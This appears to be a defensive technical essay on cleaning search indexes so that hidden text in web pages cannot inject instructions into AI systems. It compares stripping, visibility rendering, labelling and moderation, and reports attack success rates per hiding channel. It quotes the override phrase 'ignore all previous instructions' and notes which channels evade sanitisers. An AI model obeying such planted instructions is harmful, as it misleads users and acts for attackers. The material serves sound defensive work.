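A company that builds a search index can choose which text a model receives, even when it can't change how well someone else's model resists hidden instructions. It can remove hidden markup and characters, index only what appears on the rendered page, or keep hidden text and label it. If the company also runs the platform, it can show hidden text to moderators or reject posts that contain it.

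| Strategy | What happens to hidden text | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip | Fixed rules delete it | Milliseconds per page, and some useful text | Misses hiding methods that have no rule |
| Index only visible text | A browser draws the page, and the pipeline leaves out what it doesn't display | Seconds per page | Can lose image descriptions and collapsed answers |
| Label | It enters the index with a note of where it was | Changes to the extractor and the index | The model may ignore the label |
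| Show or refuse | Moderators read it, or the author has to remove it | People's time | Works only on the company's own platform |

### Stripping markup and characters

Stripping hidden text usually takes two passes. The first parses the HTML and deletes comments, hidden elements and unwanted attributes. The second deletes invisible characters from the extracted text. Both passes are fast. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), for example, describes a filter for job applications that checks and cleans a short document in about half a millisecond.

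The AWS guide *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* shows that when a Java program deletes an invisible character, stray fragments on either side can join to form another. The filter should therefore delete stray fragments too, and repeat until the text stops changing. Python stores these characters whole, so one pass is enough there.

Guo and Wei measured how much stripping helps. Their test collection, OpenRAG-Soc, was released in January 2026 and has 6,200 pages with text planted in five channels. About half of the pages hide this text and the rest display it. They tested one retriever that scores shared words (BM25) and three that compare meanings (E5, BGE and Contriever). The language models were Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 14B, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.

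One study compared an uncleaned index with a sanitised index and a normalised one. Normalisation combined NFKC with a rule that deleted control characters, because NFKC alone would have left zero-width characters in place. A final condition used both kinds of cleaning and required the model to cite a retrieved passage in every sentence and rewrite any sentence without a citation. In all conditions, the prompt told the model not to follow instructions in retrieved text.

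The table gives the attack success rate for each channel.

| Channel | Pages | No cleaning | Sanitisation | Normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 1,330 | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 1,280 | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 1,280 | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility labels | 980 | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
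| Zero-width characters | 1,330 | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average of the channels | | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitisation reduced the average by (24.9 − 13.1) / 24.9, or 47%. Normalisation reduced it by 14%, and all defences together by 81%.

Each kind of cleaning works on some channels and does almost nothing for the others. Sanitisation cut the rates for hidden elements, off-screen text and alt text by 60% to 67%. It barely changed the rate for zero-width characters, because a sanitiser edits tags and attributes and these characters are in the text between the tags. Normalisation cut the zero-width rate by 66%. Neither step did much about accessibility labels, which are ordinary letters in an attribute that the sanitiser probably allowed.

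The citation rule must therefore explain most of the fall in the label rate from 9.6% to 5.1%. It probably mattered elsewhere too. Averaging the better of the two cleaning results for each channel gives about 10%, so the rule seems to account for the remaining drop to 4.7%.

The success rate for that channel is 12.3%, although it should be close to zero if sanitisation deletes hidden elements. This is probably because half of the collection displays the planted text, and a sanitiser is supposed to keep visible text.

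### The price, and what still gets through

Cleaning made the search results slightly worse. On pages without attacks, a measure based on the position of the first relevant result fell from 0.462 to 0.450, and the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. Some of the deleted text had presumably helped match pages to questions. Sanitisation added 31 milliseconds to a typical response of about one second, and normalisation added 5 milliseconds. Cleaning each page once, when it is indexed, would avoid some of this delay.

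Guo and Wei also planted instructions in 2,350 real pages from blogs, forums and software documentation. These instructions succeeded 22.7% of the time without defences and 4.3% with all of them. When people acting as attackers adapted the instructions, the rates rose to 28.9% and 5.4%. The defences reduced the success rate by 81% in both tests, but the researchers have not tested an attacker who knows the system's exact prompt.

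Visible commands in the body of a page made up 49% of the attacks that succeeded despite the defences. If that share applies to the 4.7% average success rate, about 2.3% of all attacks succeeded through visible commands, which removing or exposing hidden text would not stop. Another 31% of the successful attacks involved invisible or look-alike characters in code samples, which normalisation can miss. In the remaining 20%, the user's question resembled the planted instruction.

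Barach's results follow the same pattern. Of the commands planted in 72 job applications, 12 still worked after all the filters had run. This matches the number of reworded commands that were in plain text or had only invisible or look-alike characters mixed into their letters. Barach used a simulated model, so the result shows what the filters let through, not how a real model would respond.

The models tested in OpenRAG-Soc are small or old by current standards. Three have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest, Llama 3 70B, dates from 2024. Newer commercial models follow far fewer injected instructions even without cleaning, so cleaning is unlikely to lower the share they follow by 12 or 20 percentage points.

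Cleaning should still help with any model, since no model can follow text it doesn't receive. The citation rule is less certain to work with other models because they have to apply it themselves. The rule also does little against hidden false claims, which a model can repeat and cite correctly. Recent assistants often adopted the hidden claim about a security certificate in Li's test, so for a company with a strong model, false claims may be the better reason to clean its index.

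### Why a script filter leaves hidden text alone

The sanitiser in OpenRAG-Soc was DOMPurify, a widely used tool from the security company Cure53. According to its documentation, Cure53's *DOMPurify*, the tool is meant to prevent cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's post runs a program in other visitors' browsers. A hidden sentence can't run a program, so a sanitiser can leave it in place and still serve that purpose.

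The table shows what DOMPurify does by default, based on the lists of permitted tags and attributes that Cure53 published with version 3.2.4.

| Part of a post | DOMPurify's default |
|---|---|
| HTML comment | Removed |
| Alt text and titles | Kept |
| Accessibility labels | Kept |
| Collapsed section | Kept |
| Element with the "hidden" attribute | Kept, still hidden |
| Text with display:none in its own style | Kept, still hidden |
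| Invisible Unicode characters | Kept |

The documentation for a later version, 3.4.11, still lists CSS as allowed by default. Sanitisation cut attacks in alt text by 60%, but the defaults would have left alt text unchanged, so Guo and Wei presumably changed the settings. The default for accessibility labels fits their result much better. Developers can turn these labels off with a single option.

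HTML sanitizers can also forbid styles, as a developer proposed in GitLab's *Disallow style tag and attributes from DOMPurify's default config*. On a forum, removing styles makes a hidden sentence visible, so readers can report it. In an indexing pipeline, it keeps the sentence but deletes the evidence that someone hid it, so an indexer should detect hidden text before removing any styles.

When DOMPurify removes a tag that isn't on its allowlist, it usually keeps the text inside. This is sensible for a web page, where readers shouldn't lose a paragraph because its tag is unusual, but it means that "sanitised" text can still include everything an author put in that tag.

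Browsers now have a built-in sanitiser. According to MDN's *Default sanitizer configuration*, the sanitiser's default settings remove comments and custom data attributes as well as dangerous code. A different setting, removeUnsafe, deletes only what could run a script and leaves comments in. A developer therefore needs to know which setting a platform uses to tell whether it removes comments.

### Indexing only what a person can see

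A list of hiding methods is never complete, so the alternative is to render the page and check which words appear. A program can open the page in a headless browser, wait for its scripts to finish, and test each piece of text for size, position, colour and anything covering it. Khodayari and colleagues did this for their visibility counts, but their contrast threshold would be too strict for an index because it would discard grey text that most people can read.

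Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, uses a picture of the page instead. PhantomLint works on PDF and HTML files as follows:

1. It divides the document into small blocks of text.
2. It looks in each block for wording close in meaning to ten stock phrases, such as "give a positive review".
3. If it finds any, it works out which part of the page the block occupies and takes a picture of that area.
4. It runs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the picture back into text.
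5. It reports any suspicious words that are in the block but missing from the picture.

PhantomLint looks for text that software can extract from a document but OCR can't read on the rendered page, using OCR to approximate what a person would see. The method doesn't depend on how the author hid the words. Murray tried nine ways of hiding text in 26 made-up documents, including a font that draws every letter as a blank, and PhantomLint found the hidden prompt each time.

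It also found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that contained one, and did not flag six documents in which the prompt was visible. It wrongly flagged three (0.092%) of 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. All three false alarms came from OCR mistakes next to sentences that resembled a prompt.

PhantomLint's perfect detection score can't show how well the tool would do with unfamiliar wording. Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on PhantomLint's list. A hidden false claim about a café's opening hours would match none of the ten phrases, so PhantomLint would never take the picture.

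A company could skip the phrase check and compare every block with its picture. That would catch false claims, but every OCR mistake and every closed section would count as hidden text, and the false alarm rate would be far above 0.092%. The company would also need to examine the differences rather than simply index the OCR output, which makes a poor index. If OCR misreads "8 to 4" as "3 to 4", the index should keep the extracted version.

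### Testing a detector against innocent hidden text

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, show that a test can easily make a detector look better than it is. Their July 2026 collection has 29,322 generated PDFs, of which 9,774 contain hidden instructions. To make the test fairer, they pair each injected file with a harmless file made from the same original document. A detector that has only learned to recognise altered PDFs will raise false alarms on the harmless files.

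Their best detector combines features of the PDF's structure with its extracted text. On 2,919 files not used in training, it missed 2 of the 973 injected files and raised 78 false alarms. It classified 95.9% of the 1,946 paired files correctly, which means about 80 errors. Nearly all of the false alarms must therefore have been on the harmless partners, about 8% of which it flagged, rather than on the other clean files.

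Suppose a forum has 5,000 posts with innocent hidden text and 10 with hidden instructions. A detector with the same error rates would probably find all 10 but also raise about 400 false alarms. Someone who had tested it only on ordinary posts would have expected almost none.

A simpler detector, which only counted words, got a perfect score. The researchers checked which words it relied on and found markers that their own software had added to the injected files. Documents from anyone else wouldn't contain those markers. A company can make the same mistake by planting test instructions with one script and then training a filter on the results.

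Thienpreecha and Subramanian also trained the best detector without certain kinds of attack, then tested it on the kinds they had left out. When the first letters of lines or words spelled out the instructions, the detector gave the injected file the higher score in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. An equivalent test for a forum would leave one channel, such as alt text, out of the training data and check whether the filter still catches instructions hidden there. PhantomLint has no matched test of this kind, because only six of Murray's real documents had a visible prompt and the conference papers weren't chosen for having innocent hidden text.

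### Keeping the text with a label

Labelling preserves where each passage came from, which extraction normally discards. The extractor records whether the passage was in the body, an image description or a collapsed section, and the pipeline stores this with every chunk. When a chunk enters the prompt, the pipeline puts markers around the passage that identify the type of text and show that a member of the public wrote it.

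In Barach's system, the markers and an instruction to treat the enclosed text as data take up only about 55 tokens. The software also has to delete any copies of the markers from the post, or the post's author could make the labelled passage seem to end early.

It is unclear how much protection labels give. Barach reports that markers without any filters stopped every attack, but the simulated model was programmed to obey commands outside the markers and ignore those inside, so this result was almost inevitable. Barach acknowledges that real models respect such markers only partly. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates when models received HTML instead of plain text, which is mildly encouraging, but nobody appears to have tested a label marking a particular sentence as invisible to readers.

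Labelling makes most sense for hidden text that has a proper use, such as image descriptions. It is safer to delete HTML comments, which no reader needs.

Labelling hidden text also doesn't change its effect on ranking if the retriever scores the labelled words like any others. The index can store image descriptions in a separate field with less weight, so that they help people find photographs without pushing a keyword-stuffed post above better ones.

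### Showing it to moderators, or refusing it

A platform can also show moderators the text that machines receive. The simplest way is to expand collapsed sections in the review queue and list comments, unused link definitions and image descriptions below the post. A better way is to run the platform's own extractor on each new post and highlight any extracted text that is missing from the rendered version.

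Most hidden text is innocent, so the platform should be selective about what it highlights for moderators. If AI-directed hidden text were as common as Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, a forum with 10,000 new posts a day would have about one such post a day to review, which a volunteer team could manage. Highlighting all hidden text would give moderators many times more to review, and they would soon stop reading it.

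Refusing a post at submission keeps its hidden text from reaching crawlers. It can also help honest authors, who may not know they have pasted in invisible characters, because the platform can show them the characters and offer to remove them.

A broad rule against hidden text would block many people who did nothing wrong, such as anyone who fills in a GitHub project's bug report template. Refusing posts works better when the hidden text has no plausible legitimate use, such as a long message in tag characters. Barach recommends that people review flagged job applications instead of letting software reject them, because a false alarm harms a real applicant. Wrongly blocking a new forum member's first post may also drive that person away.

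AWS's Bedrock Guardrails service can reject text that contains tag characters, but it can't remove the characters and pass on the rest. AWS advises customers to test the blocking rule on their normal traffic first, and to use a program that strips the characters if the rule blocks too much.

Reviewing or refusing posts at submission doesn't deal with posts already on the site, and a wiki has to check edits to templates as well as articles. A company that indexes other people's platforms can't use this strategy, though it can send suspicious pages to its own staff before indexing them.

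### What cleaning can break

Deleting alt text is harder to justify than deleting other hidden text, because it may be the only text that answers a question such as which cafés have a chalkboard outside. The 27.8% attack rate for alt text in OpenRAG-Soc is a good reason for caution, but labelling alt text and lowering its search weight preserves the information. A company whose AI agent can send messages or spend money might still reasonably delete alt text.

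Collapsed answers are easier to keep in the index. Indexing only visible text would drop the café's holiday hours, because their section is closed when the page loads. The program can open every section before it reads the page, and index each section's text with its heading. It should open spoilers too, but label them as spoilers.

Damage to emoji and scripts such as Persian matters most when it appears in the public post. AWS accepts that its filter turns some flag emoji into plain black flags, because this affects only a few flags and doesn't matter for most business uses. An English forum can tolerate some of this damage in its indexed copy, but a Persian or Thai forum needs rules that keep joiners and word breaks where they have a function, even in the index.

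Rendering a large crawl is slow. Khodayari and colleagues waited 30 seconds for each page to load, so one browser would need about 1,140 years to render their 1.2 billion pages, and a thousand browsers would need more than a year. They instead searched for phrases first and rendered only about 3,200 pages, which would take one browser a little over a day. PhantomLint is slower, averaging 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop from 2021.

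Rendering is manageable for a single forum. At 30 seconds per page, 20 browsers could render a hundred thousand pages in less than two days. Most of these pages don't need a browser, because the platform has already stripped members' styles and a parser can recognise the remaining channels for hiding text. The company can render the pages where styles or scripts make visibility uncertain, plus a random sample to check for hidden text that its parser missed.

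### An ingestion procedure

The order of the steps matters, since some of them destroy information that others need. A company indexing a user-editable platform could proceed as follows:

1. **Save the original.** Store the source or HTML exactly as it arrived, with its address, revision number and time. Keep this copy out of the search index and away from AI agents, and delete it when the law or the platform's rules require that.
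2. **Build the reader's version.** Convert markdown with the platform's own software, and use wiki pages after their templates have run. This drops unused link definitions and unused template values.
3. **Mark what is visible.** Parse the HTML and record where each passage came from and whether a reader can see it. Open collapsed sections, and render the page if the parser can't tell. Do this before removing any styles.
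4. **Delete text that has no use for readers.** This includes comments, hidden elements and data attributes. Note what the filter removed by comparing its output with the saved original. DOMPurify keeps a list of its own deletions, but Cure53 warns against using it for security decisions.
5. **Clean the characters.** Work on the extracted text, keep invisible characters that have a function, and repeat until nothing changes. Use NFKC only for a separate copy that the search engine matches against.
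6. **Send suspicious cases to a person.** Hold back a page if its hidden text addresses an AI system or contradicts the visible text. Don't reject a page merely for having hidden text.
7. **Cut the text into chunks and keep the labels.** Each chunk should carry the heading of its section and a note of which passages are image descriptions or collapsed text.
8. **Prepare for visible attacks.** Put markers around retrieved text in the prompt, require citations, and don't let the model take risky actions without approval.
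9. **Test the whole chain.** Run a page with a harmless marker word in each channel after every software update, and check which words reach the prompt.

After these steps, the index entry for the café post could look like this:

```
Body:               The café on Mill Lane is open 8 to 4.
Image description:  Chalkboard beside the café door
Collapsed section:  Holiday hours: Closed 24 December to 2 January.
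Removed:            1 HTML comment, 32 characters
```

The comment about the phone call in March is still in the saved original, where staff can read it if a user complains about an answer. When the company adds a rule for a new hiding method, it can clean old posts by rerunning the process from step 2 on the saved copies, without crawling the forum again. The words on the chalkboard are still missing because they exist only in the photograph. To include "Closed Mondays", the company would have to run OCR on the image or ask the member for a better description.
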